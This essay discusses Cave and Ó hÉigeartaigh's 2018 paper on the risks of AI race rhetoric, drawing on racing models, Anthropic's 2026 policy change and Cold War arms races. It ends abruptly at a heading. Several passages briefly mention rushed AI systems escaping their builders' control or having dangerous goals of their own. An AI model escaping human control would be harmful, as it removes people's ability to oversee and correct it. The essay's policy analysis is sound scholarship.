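# Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on the rhetoric and risks of an AI race

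## What did Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in 2018?

An "AI race" usually means a competition between countries or companies to be the first to build powerful artificial intelligence (AI). In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that such a race would be risky, and that describing AI development as a race is risky too. These risks include cutting corners on safety and governance (the rules and oversight that apply to AI) and a higher chance of conflict. They also discussed what AI researchers could do about these risks and other ways to describe AI development.

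Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave both ran research centres at the University of Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival. Cave was executive director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to CSER's announcement that the paper had won a prize. A profile on the website OODA Loop describes Cave as a former senior official in the British Foreign Office who took part in treaty negotiations that later unravelled, with Brexit among the consequences. He told the interviewer that he knew what happens when well-meant international efforts go wrong.

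The five-page paper is dated 15 November 2017. The talk took place on 2 February 2018 in New Orleans, at the first conference on AI, Ethics and Society (AIES), which two scientific societies for AI and computing ran jointly. According to AIES's *Program Guide* (2018), the talk had a ten-minute slot in a session on governance, followed by a panel with the session's other speakers. The paper shared the best-paper award with work by Rahul Iyer and colleagues on making the internal states of a deep-learning system visible to people. The Partnership on AI, an organisation of leading AI firms that compete with one another, sponsored the award. Cave was also one of more than forty members of the conference's programme committee. The prize is good evidence that people in the young field of AI ethics cared about the subject in early 2018, but weaker evidence that the argument is right.

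### The setting in 2017

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh observed that talk of an AI race was spreading, sometimes in a military context but also well beyond it. They thought it reflected real shifts in strategy. They cited industrial research groups competing for a limited pool of talented researchers, and states such as China announcing ambitious goals for global leadership in AI.

China's government said in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. By April 2019, more than a dozen other governments had announced national AI initiatives, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), a critique of race talk from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A target like China's is ambiguous, because a government can want to lead an industry, such as shipbuilding or solar panels, without believing that whoever comes second loses everything.

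The best-known remark of 2017 came on 1 September, when Russian president Vladimir Putin told a television audience of a million schoolchildren that AI was the future of all humankind and that whoever led in it would become "the ruler of the world". Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, responded on Twitter that competition between nations for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.

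Putin's remark changed as people repeated it. The fuller version, in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), includes a sentence about colossal opportunities and "threats that are difficult to predict". The quotation that opens CNAS's *Putin and Musk are right* (2017), published a few days after the speech, lacks that sentence. In *Killer Apps*, Putin's "whoever" has become "the nation that leads". These aren't serious misquotations, but the shorter versions sound more like an announcement of a contest between states and less like a comment on a technology with its own dangers.

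### Narrative, rhetoric, race and advantage

The phrase "AI race" runs together several things, and the argument of 2018 only works if the reader keeps them apart.

The race narrative is the story that rivals are competing to reach powerful AI first and that the winner gains a lasting advantage. A target date for AI leadership does not by itself imply either claim. Race rhetoric is the use of this story in speeches, policy papers, lobbying and the press. Putin's remark is one example. Another is OpenAI's argument, described in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that certain copyright rules would damage American prospects in a race with China to AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable people.

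An actual race is a competition in which at least two parties speed up their work to get there first. As *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts it, "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." A country that hurries because it wrongly believes a rival is hurrying is not in a race, although it may suffer many of the harms of one and may soon start one.

Later papers differ on whether an actual race has accompanied the rhetoric. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the rhetoric has moved towards racing and that some people believe a race has begun, but that no race to AGI was under way in 2025. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines that cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, comes close to the opposite view, saying that an AI race had long been established in practice and in less public discussions.

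Ó hÉigeartaigh's later writing is more sceptical about the race with China than the 2018 paper was. He concludes, in a line quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that the story of a race between China and the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2018, he and Cave listed China's ambitions among the real changes behind the rhetoric. The two positions are compatible, since a state can want to lead in AI without trying to reach superintelligence first.

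Decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The title of the 2018 paper has only "strategic advantage", which is broader. A country whose drones were better than its neighbours' for five years would have a strategic advantage, but probably not a decisive one. How much a government would risk to come first depends heavily on which of the two it thinks it would gain. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay critical of racing, coins the term DSA-AI for AI that might give the United States a decisive lead, because it treats the promise of such AI as what fuels the arms race.

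### Dangers of the story and dangers of the race

The short summary in the conference programme mentions only the risks of the race narrative. The published abstract adds the risks of "an actual competitive race to develop AI", and gives corner-cutting and conflict as examples. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore considered two possible causes of harm, the narrative and the race itself, and the examples are not specific to either one.

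Separating the causes is useful because the remedies differ. Suppose officials believe a foreign rival is a few months behind, so they drop a planned rule that would have made developers test their systems before release. If the rival is years behind or working on something else, the public has lost the rule for nothing, and better information would have saved it. If the rival really is close, better information only confirms the pressure, and the government must either reach some agreement with the rival or accept the risk of losing.

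There can also be a race with hardly any narrative. Two companies may hurry to release a product first, and bid for the same engineers, without any story about who will rule the world. They would keep competing even if every politician stopped using the word "race", so changing how people talk removes only the part of the danger that the talk causes.

Corner-cutting on safety is the easier harm to picture. A developer under time pressure tests less, or releases a system with faults it knows about. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* also describes a change of attitude, in which developers come to see ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them from research and deployment. It adds that a race, real or imagined, makes cooperation and dialogue between research groups and companies less likely. That would also harm safety, since a group that has found a dangerous fault might not tell its competitors.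 These arguments concern what people would do under pressure, and the review presents no measurements of how often they do it.

Corner-cutting on governance happens among lawmakers and regulators, so rhetoric may do harm there even if nothing changes in a laboratory. In its argument about copyright, OpenAI used the race narrative against a rule, as someone who accepted the 2018 argument would expect. This alone does not show that lawmakers gave way because of the narrative, or that the rule was a good one.

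Musk had made much the same point about conflict ten weeks before the date on the paper. The reasoning depends on the second half of the race narrative. A government that believes second place means permanent subordination has a reason to act against its rival while it still can, even if that belief is false. It would have little reason to do anything drastic if it expected only a year or two of weaker products.

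CNAS published a similar argument for foreign-policy readers the following year. *Killer Apps* argues that the narrative of an AI arms race rests on a mistaken view of the risks from AI and introduces "significant new risks". It also argues that the real danger for each country is not falling behind its competitors. The close overlap with Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests that their worry was not limited to people who study existential risk.

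Winning the race would create a different kind of danger. Even if the winner had skipped no safety test and started no war, a decisive strategic advantage would put one government or company in a position to dominate everyone else. Some prominent people see a win by the right side as the goal. *Against racing to AGI* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* responds bluntly that Americans who want AI to make American values dominate the world's future either assume that those values are superior to other countries' or don't care what would be good for those countries. This argument seems too hasty, because one could prefer an American lead to a Chinese one as the lesser evil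 without thinking that either is good. But the lesser-evil defence only works if somebody is likely to win decisively, and that assumption is part of the race narrative and needs its own evidence.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote of "potential risks". This modest claim is much easier to defend than the claim that race rhetoric had already caused harm, because talk of an AI race was too recent in 2017 to have left much evidence of its effects.

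### The role of researchers and the search for another description

The response that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh explored depends partly on the research community. Their description of the setting suggests that researchers might have some influence. If companies are competing for a limited pool of talented people, those people are hard to replace, and employers have a reason to listen when they object. The New Orleans audience suited this message because it included technical researchers, lawyers and philosophers, and the sponsors included DeepMind's ethics group and IBM's AI research arm.

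Researchers had already shown some willingness to act together. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* notes that many leading AI researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, in support of the norm that AI should serve prosocial ends. But signing a letter takes little effort. The scarcity that gives researchers influence also raises their pay, and talk of a race helps bring money into their field, so some of the people best placed to resist the rhetoric gain from it.

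Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also briefly discussed alternatives to the race framing. The programme's summary mentions alternative ways to *develop* AI, while the published abstract refers to other ways "the rush to develop powerful AI could be framed" to foster collaboration and responsible progress. The abstract's version is more modest, because it takes the rush as given and proposes that people describe it differently in the hope that they will then behave differently.

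*The Ethics of AI Ethics* mentions two other descriptions in use at the time: "AI for Global Good", from a 2017 summit of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, and "AI4People", from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues. Both phrases imply that one country's gain need not be another's loss. For much of AI this is plainly true. A program that finds tumours in scans is no less useful to a hospital in Lyon because a hospital in Shanghai has it too. For weapons it is mostly false, since the value of a better weapon depends on what the other side has. This may be why the spread of race talk from military matters to AI in general deserved attention, since it applied a way of thinking that suits some uses of AI to many that it does not suit.

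A new description probably would not be enough. Beyond a change of wording, the review calls for people to stop thinking in terms of in-groups and out-groups, and argues that a race might then become global cooperation. That is a lot to ask of governments that distrust each other, and a slogan about shared benefit will not by itself show them what their rivals are building.

### Whether the warning spreads the idea

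Anyone who warns about an AI race also repeats the idea of one. Even people who read only the title of the 2018 paper see the words "an AI race for strategic advantage."

The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has an entry called *AI race*, which notes that people sometimes cite AI races as an example of an information hazard, a risk from the spread of true information. In one mathematical model, for example, the danger rises once teams learn how capable they or their rivals are. The worry about warnings is slightly different, because it doesn't involve facts about anyone's capabilities. A reader could fully accept a warning that race talk is dangerous and still come away thinking mainly that there is a race and that it would be bad to lose.

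The response to Musk's message shows how easily this can happen. He had named competition over AI as a likely cause of world war. Within days, a headline at CNAS said that he and Putin were both right that "whoever masters AI will run the world", which turned his warning about the race into evidence of how much there was to gain by winning it.

The worry applies less to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, for two reasons. A head of state had already presented the idea to a million schoolchildren on television, so a five-page paper at an ethics conference could not have spread it much further. They also looked for other ways to talk about AI, which readers could use instead, whereas Musk's message contained only the prediction. The risk is greater for warnings that reach a large public and offer no alternative to the idea of a race.

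## How could talk of a race cause the danger it describes?

Talk of a race does damage only if somebody acts on it. A foreign government might speed up its own AI work in response. Developers who fear losing might spend less time on safety. Lawmakers might drop a safety rule because keeping it looks like giving in to a rival. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

### A rival starts racing

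Suppose American officials say they are racing China to superintelligence, but China isn't trying to get there first. If Chinese officials hear this and come to believe that the Americans are hurrying and that the winner will dominate everyone else, carrying on at their own pace looks reckless, so they put more money and computing power into developing AI. American officials see the new spending and conclude that China was racing all along.

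*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative of a race takes hold. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology of essays from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, warns that the race framing could be self-fulfilling whether or not it is accurate.

Talk of a race is easy to find. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The later steps, from talk to danger, are only plausible. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China was still not obviously racing in 2026, so either American talk is not enough by itself to make China race, or it has not done so yet.

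How a government would react depends on what it thinks it can gain. *Against racing to AGI* presents the view of those who favour racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Each country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other one races. A country therefore does better by racing whether the other holds back (4 points rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). If those were the real payoffs, talk about a rival's intentions shouldn't matter much, since a sensible government would race anyway.

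Talk matters more if the payoffs are different. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2 points, because a rushed system might escape the control of the country that built it. A government should then hold back if its rival holds back (3 against 2) and race if its rival races (2 against 0). With these invented numbers, holding back is better only if the chance that the rival will race is below one in three. A few alarming speeches could push an official's estimate of that chance above one in three. *Against racing to AGI* takes a similar position. It accepts that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but denies that any opponent is certain to, and argues that a country can influence the other side's choice.

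### Developers trade safety for speed

Five years before the New Orleans conference, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presented a simple mathematical model of developers under competitive pressure. The three researchers thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh for discussions about it.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

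A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much worse it thinks a rival's success is than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other team can overtake it by dropping just below 0.4. Overtaking would give the second team almost a 0.4 chance of success, while staying behind is worth only 0.3 to it (0.6 times 0.5), so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the second team would have to drop below 0.2 to win, and staying behind is worth 0.2. The second team then has no reason to take the extra risk, so the leader can stay at 0.4.

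In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is whatever remains. With the lead fixed at 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The technology and the teams' abilities are the same in every row. Only the teams' attitude to losing changes.

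Race rhetoric could raise enmity, though this is an illustration added here and Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss rhetoric. It fits their advice to lower enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects, since a story in which second place means permanent subordination would work against that. An extreme case is the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The three fear that officials could similarly come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Taken literally, the slogan describes an enmity above 1, which the model doesn't cover.

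Rhetoric could also raise the risk by making a leader underestimate its lead. A leader with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 would choose a safety level of 0.8. If alarming reports convinced it that its lead was only 0.2, it would choose 0.4, and the risk would rise from 20% to 60% even though its actual lead had not changed.

The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that all teams feel the same enmity and that only the first AI matters, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model shows that the reasoning is consistent, but it isn't evidence that any real developer has behaved this way.

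Evidence from companies is harder to interpret. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its team for aligning superintelligence (making it act as its developers intend). *Against racing to AGI* notes that the company had reportedly broken a promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to that work. Ordinary commercial pressure or an internal disagreement could explain this loss of safety work at a leading developer just as well as talk of a race with China could.

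### Knowing how close the rival is

Armstrong and colleagues found that even accurate information about rivals can increase the danger, so correcting exaggerated talk won't necessarily make a race safer. A leading team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions, whereas a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if that capability is low.

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give an average risk of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. The order of the last two can reverse when enmity is low and capability matters less. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both know both.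 Complete ignorance is still the safest case, at 50%, but companies can't be made to forget what they know about their own capabilities.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relaxed that assumption by letting luck affect who wins. In their model, two states compete, and "decisiveness" measures how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When decisiveness is extremely high, the leader's safety level is again its lead divided by enmity.

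Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. Knowing a rival's capability can lower or raise the risk, because states may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite earlier modelling by Stafford and colleagues, in which a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and so raise the risk.

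Correcting race rhetoric with facts is therefore safest when the feared rival turns out to be far behind, or when nobody expects a small lead to decide who wins.

### Regulation looks like surrender

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. A legislator who accepts this idea sees any delay as an advantage to the other side, and no longer asks whether a rule prevents more harm than it causes.

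Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the sacrifice does not bring even the benefits meant to justify it. The first is a lasting lead, but he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The second is faster innovation, but he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. The third is national security, which he expects the sacrifice to weaken through easier disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, wider access to biological weapons after that, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. If every country makes the sacrifice for these reasons, all of them end up less safe, which explains his title.

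The point about the shrinking gap is his strongest, but supporters of racing can use it too. They will say that this is no time to slow down if the other side is only two per cent behind. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a small lead makes the leader careless. The point about innovation is weaker, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation and may not apply to AI.

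There is good evidence that people use the race as an argument against rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The measure did not become law, so the argument persuaded some lawmakers but not enough of them. Another of Abiri's examples is less clear. Vice President J.D. Vance told the 2025 Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry "just as it's taking off". A politician could make that complaint about growth even if there were no rival, although Vance also warned in the speech about authoritarian regimes using AI.

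It is harder to show that the argument changes votes. Abiri himself says the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it serves powerful interests, including companies that prefer freedom to accountability. If so, some of them would oppose the same rules without the race narrative and give other reasons. The narrative would make their case more respectable, and might win over a few legislators who don't share their interests. *Against the New Space Race*, a critique of comparisons between AI and the space race, also lists pressure on governments to regulate less among the harms of such talk.

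### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

The clearest case of a developer changing a safety promise because of competitors is Anthropic's revision of its safety policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had described the earlier version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the promise to pause regardless of what others do and moves some of the company's most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

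The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

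Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post on the same day. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action. The political climate was hostile to regulation, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. A single company might also be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place.

The change was smaller than it may sound. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the old policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They add that the change did not weaken any existing safeguard, and that they had already thought a pause unlikely. They still see losing the promise as a drawback, because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to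 weaken their own commitments. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept the appendix on competitors. The rule about its own lead closely resembles the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which only a team that is well ahead can be careful without risking defeat.

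The case is mixed evidence about rhetoric. A company's published reasons may flatter it, and these also suit a business that earns money by releasing models. Taken at face value, they show that expected competition can weaken a safety commitment before the feared situation arrives. But the competitors are other developers, and the policy doesn't mention a race with China. Race rhetoric influenced the decision, if at all, through the political climate. If it helped to turn Washington against regulation, it also helped to remove the rules that would have let a careful company slow down without falling behind. Anthropic's own words support the claim that the climate affected its decision, but the claim that rhetoric affected the climate is a reasonable guess.

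### Whether fear could pay for safety

People who are afraid of a rival may also spend more on protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on AGI reportedly influenced American policy circles, argued that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. The racing model partly supports his argument. With an enmity of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. But if the campaign for a bigger lead also doubles enmity, the risk returns to 60%.

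Whoever holds the lead must also choose to use it for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned, and that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not start a war to stop the United States from building it first.

A better version of the objection is that alignment research needs advanced systems, both to study and to help with the work. *Against racing to AGI* sets out this argument, although it opposes racing. If the argument is right, slowing down AI also slows down some of the research that would make it safe, so a race reduces safety less than it seems to.

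Fear probably helps most with security against theft. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest standard for protecting a model is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community. A government that worries about Chinese spies has a reason to provide that help. The same security measures would keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but they would do much less about a model that has dangerous goals of its own.

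### Whether the talk or the competition comes first

The more basic objection is that rhetoric merely follows real competition. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the talk reflected real changes, and in some historical cases deeds mattered more than words. The American government knew about the Soviet satellite programme before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, but President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. He changed his mind after the launch, and the first American satellite followed in January 1958. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret and so did not provoke its rivals into a race. On this view, governments respond to what they can see a rival doing, and asking politicians to choose better words won't change much.

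Even real competition doesn't prove that hurrying is wise. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. If champions are playing chess as hard as they can but all the prizes are for checkers, they aren't in a chess tournament in the sense that matters. Her main image is of cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. The cities don't know whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so seeing others pull is a poor reason to pull harder.

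This matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on coordination. Grace argues that both justifications hold only if the incentives are those of a race, and that fast building alone doesn't show they are. Her argument allows that the race narrative may be partly responsible for the hurry, since people who misjudge what speed will bring them must have got the idea from somewhere. But ordinary commercial pressure can also make companies hurry, so her argument doesn't prove that the narrative is to blame.

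The objection therefore limits the claim but does not defeat it. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's anthology, project director Verity Harding accepts that countries will compete over AI but argues that framing this as an arms race encourages nationalism and leaves less room for collaboration. The historian Lawrence Freedman adds that domestic pressures can drive such competitions as much as real geopolitical need does. Competition and talk of a race usually grow together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the danger. The most useful cases are those in which fear went well beyond what the facts justified, as it did over the missile gap of the late 1950s.

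## What do the Manhattan Project and the missile gap show?

The abstract of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 paper does not mention any earlier arms race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a conclusion from Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, but that conclusion is about the present.

The detailed argument from history comes from Haydn Belfield, then a colleague of Ó hÉigeartaigh at CSER. In 2022 he argued that the United States had twice "sprinted" for a dangerous weapon against an opponent who was not sprinting, first for the atomic bomb and then for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. He and a co-author made the same case to policymakers that July in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

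### The German bomb

In 1938 two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Physicists who had fled the Nazis had good reason to fear that Germany would be the first to make a weapon from it. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter he had prepared with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. At its peak in 1944, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP.

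In June 1942 Hitler decided against a full German bomb programme. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the materials and workers. Japan and the Soviet Union had no serious programme during the war either.

The Americans did not know this in 1942, but some of them learned it before the bomb was ready. In the autumn of 1944 a British colleague told Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, that there was no German programme to deter. Rotblat resigned, the only scientist to do so. Daniel Ellsberg, the nuclear analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, writes in his memoir that officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told the others why he was leaving.

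Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project continued. In July, Szilard and about seventy other scientists petitioned the government not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. They recalled that the project's original purpose was defence against Germany. The petition never reached President Truman. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

The Manhattan Project shows that a project can continue after the fear that started it has gone. By 1944 thousands of people had spent years on the bomb, and only one scientist left because of the news about Germany. Reluctance to abandon a mistake doesn't fully explain the project's last year, though, because the war with Japan gave the government a new reason to finish.

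### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM on 21 August 1957 and launched Sputnik six weeks later. The United States did not successfully test an ICBM until November 1958. Between the two tests, an official panel warned in the Gaither Report that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. By Ellsberg's account, the US Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, perhaps as early as 1959, and thousands more later in the decade. That many missiles might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, preventing the United States from striking back.

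Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Photographs from American spy planes could not disprove his claim, because they covered only part of the Soviet Union. The flights ended after the Soviets shot down one of the planes in May 1960.

Satellites solved the problem that August, when a single mission by an American Corona satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the spy-plane flights together. The first Soviet ICBM was so large that it needed heavy launch pads and a railway to supply them, so analysts knew what to look for and could rule out one region after another.

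In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Ellsberg, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, gives a lower figure of "exactly four ICBMs", all at one site, compared with about forty American ones. On either count, the gap favoured the United States.

The number also changed Ellsberg's view of Soviet aims. The Soviet Union could have gained the ability to disarm the United States with missiles only between 1959 and 1962, and Khrushchev had not tried. This "virtually demolished" Ellsberg's belief that he was facing a programme of world conquest like Hitler's.

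Again, the correction did not stop the build-up. John F. Kennedy had used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election, though historians disagree about how much he believed in it. By 1967 his administration and its successor had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

The correction may even have done some harm. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said in a speech that the United States knew it was ahead. Belfield suggests that this humiliated Khrushchev and helped to provoke both the largest nuclear test in history, nine days later, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The claim about the test is weak, because Khrushchev had announced the test four days before Gilpatric spoke. The link to Cuba is more plausible, because the failure of his bluff would have given Khrushchev a reason to look for a quick way to improve his position, and missiles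 in Cuba would have been one.

### Belfield's conclusions

Belfield thinks the first sprint may have brought the atomic bomb forward by a decade, and the second may have brought large numbers of ICBMs forward by about five years. Without the first, Soviet spies would have had no American secrets to steal, and the Soviet test of August 1949 would have come later. He wonders whether international control of the bomb would have had a better chance if nobody had built one until after Stalin's death in 1953. All of these claims are speculative, especially the one about Stalin.

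He advises people who work on AI to make sure that a rival really is sprinting before they join a sprint, to be wary of demands for secrecy, and to keep the influence they have as scarce experts. The warning about secrecy comes from both cases. In the 1950s the US Army and Navy doubted the missile gap, but the government sidelined their estimates, and it classified the 1961 correction above top secret. As a result, the people with the best access to secret information were the most misled, including Ellsberg, who wrote, "My clearances had been my undoing."

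The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article is more cautious. It accepts that some sprints are justified and that some mistaken ones do little harm. It asks governments to gather more intelligence about rivals' abilities and intentions, and to assess it soberly.

Belfield's argument differs from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's. They warned about the effects of describing AI development as a race, whether or not it is one. Belfield warns about falsely believing that a rival is racing, and his main remedy is to find out whether it is. If a rival really were racing, much of his argument would no longer apply, but theirs still would. The Manhattan Project is also a poor example of race rhetoric, because it was secret. A few hundred frightened experts and officials were enough to start it, without any speeches about who would rule the world. The missile gap is a better example, since Khrushchev's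 boasts and Kennedy's campaign were both public, although secret estimates did much of the damage there too.

Belfield mentions two further mistaken races. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 of its own. The Soviet Union had about 30 of the feared M-4 bombers in 1956 and never made more than 93. In the 1970s the Soviet Union made the mistake. President Nixon had closed the American biological weapons programme, but Soviet leaders assumed the Americans were cheating and built the largest such programme in history.

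Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. Nobody has counted how often governments make each kind of error, so a list of races based on mistaken estimates can't show that the next alarm is probably false, though it does show that very able people with secret information can be badly wrong.

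### Hindsight and the cost of losing to Hitler

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, when Germany had excellent physicists, a head start and a government bent on conquest. Belfield accepts this, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article says that the scientists were "surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942, given what they knew. His argument is stronger for 1944 and 1961, when better information arrived but changed little.

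A critic can go further and say that the sprint was right even if a German bomb was unlikely, because a German monopoly on the bomb would have been so harmful. If a monopoly would have done ten times as much harm as a needless sprint, and sprinting would have prevented it, then sprinting was worthwhile as long as the chance of a German bomb was above one in ten. With Hitler as the opponent, the harm would probably have been far more than ten times as great, so an even smaller chance would have been enough.

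The same reasoning gives less support to a sprint for AGI, because the sprint itself may be much more dangerous. If hurrying makes the builders more likely to lose control of what they build, the harm from sprinting might be 5 units instead of 1, and the chance of a rival sprint would have to be above one in two for sprinting to be worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the disagreement depends on how hard people think AGI will be to control. Those who think it will be easy can treat AGI like the bomb in 1942, but anyone else needs much better evidence that a rival is sprinting.

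### The Soviet programmes that followed

The Soviet Union was not racing hard at first, but it expanded its small atomic project enormously after Hiroshima. From the mid-1960s it built ICBMs so quickly that it had more than the United States by about 1970. Supporters of racing can argue that the Soviet Union would have competed anyway, and that the early American lead was worth having.

Belfield replies that the American sprints helped to create the Soviet competition. This is persuasive for the bomb, since the Soviet Union copied stolen American designs and Hiroshima had shown Stalin what the weapon could do. The missile case is harder to judge. The Soviet build-up came after the American one and after the humiliation over Cuba, but a superpower that already had the technology would probably have wanted more than a handful of missiles anyway.

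### Counting AI

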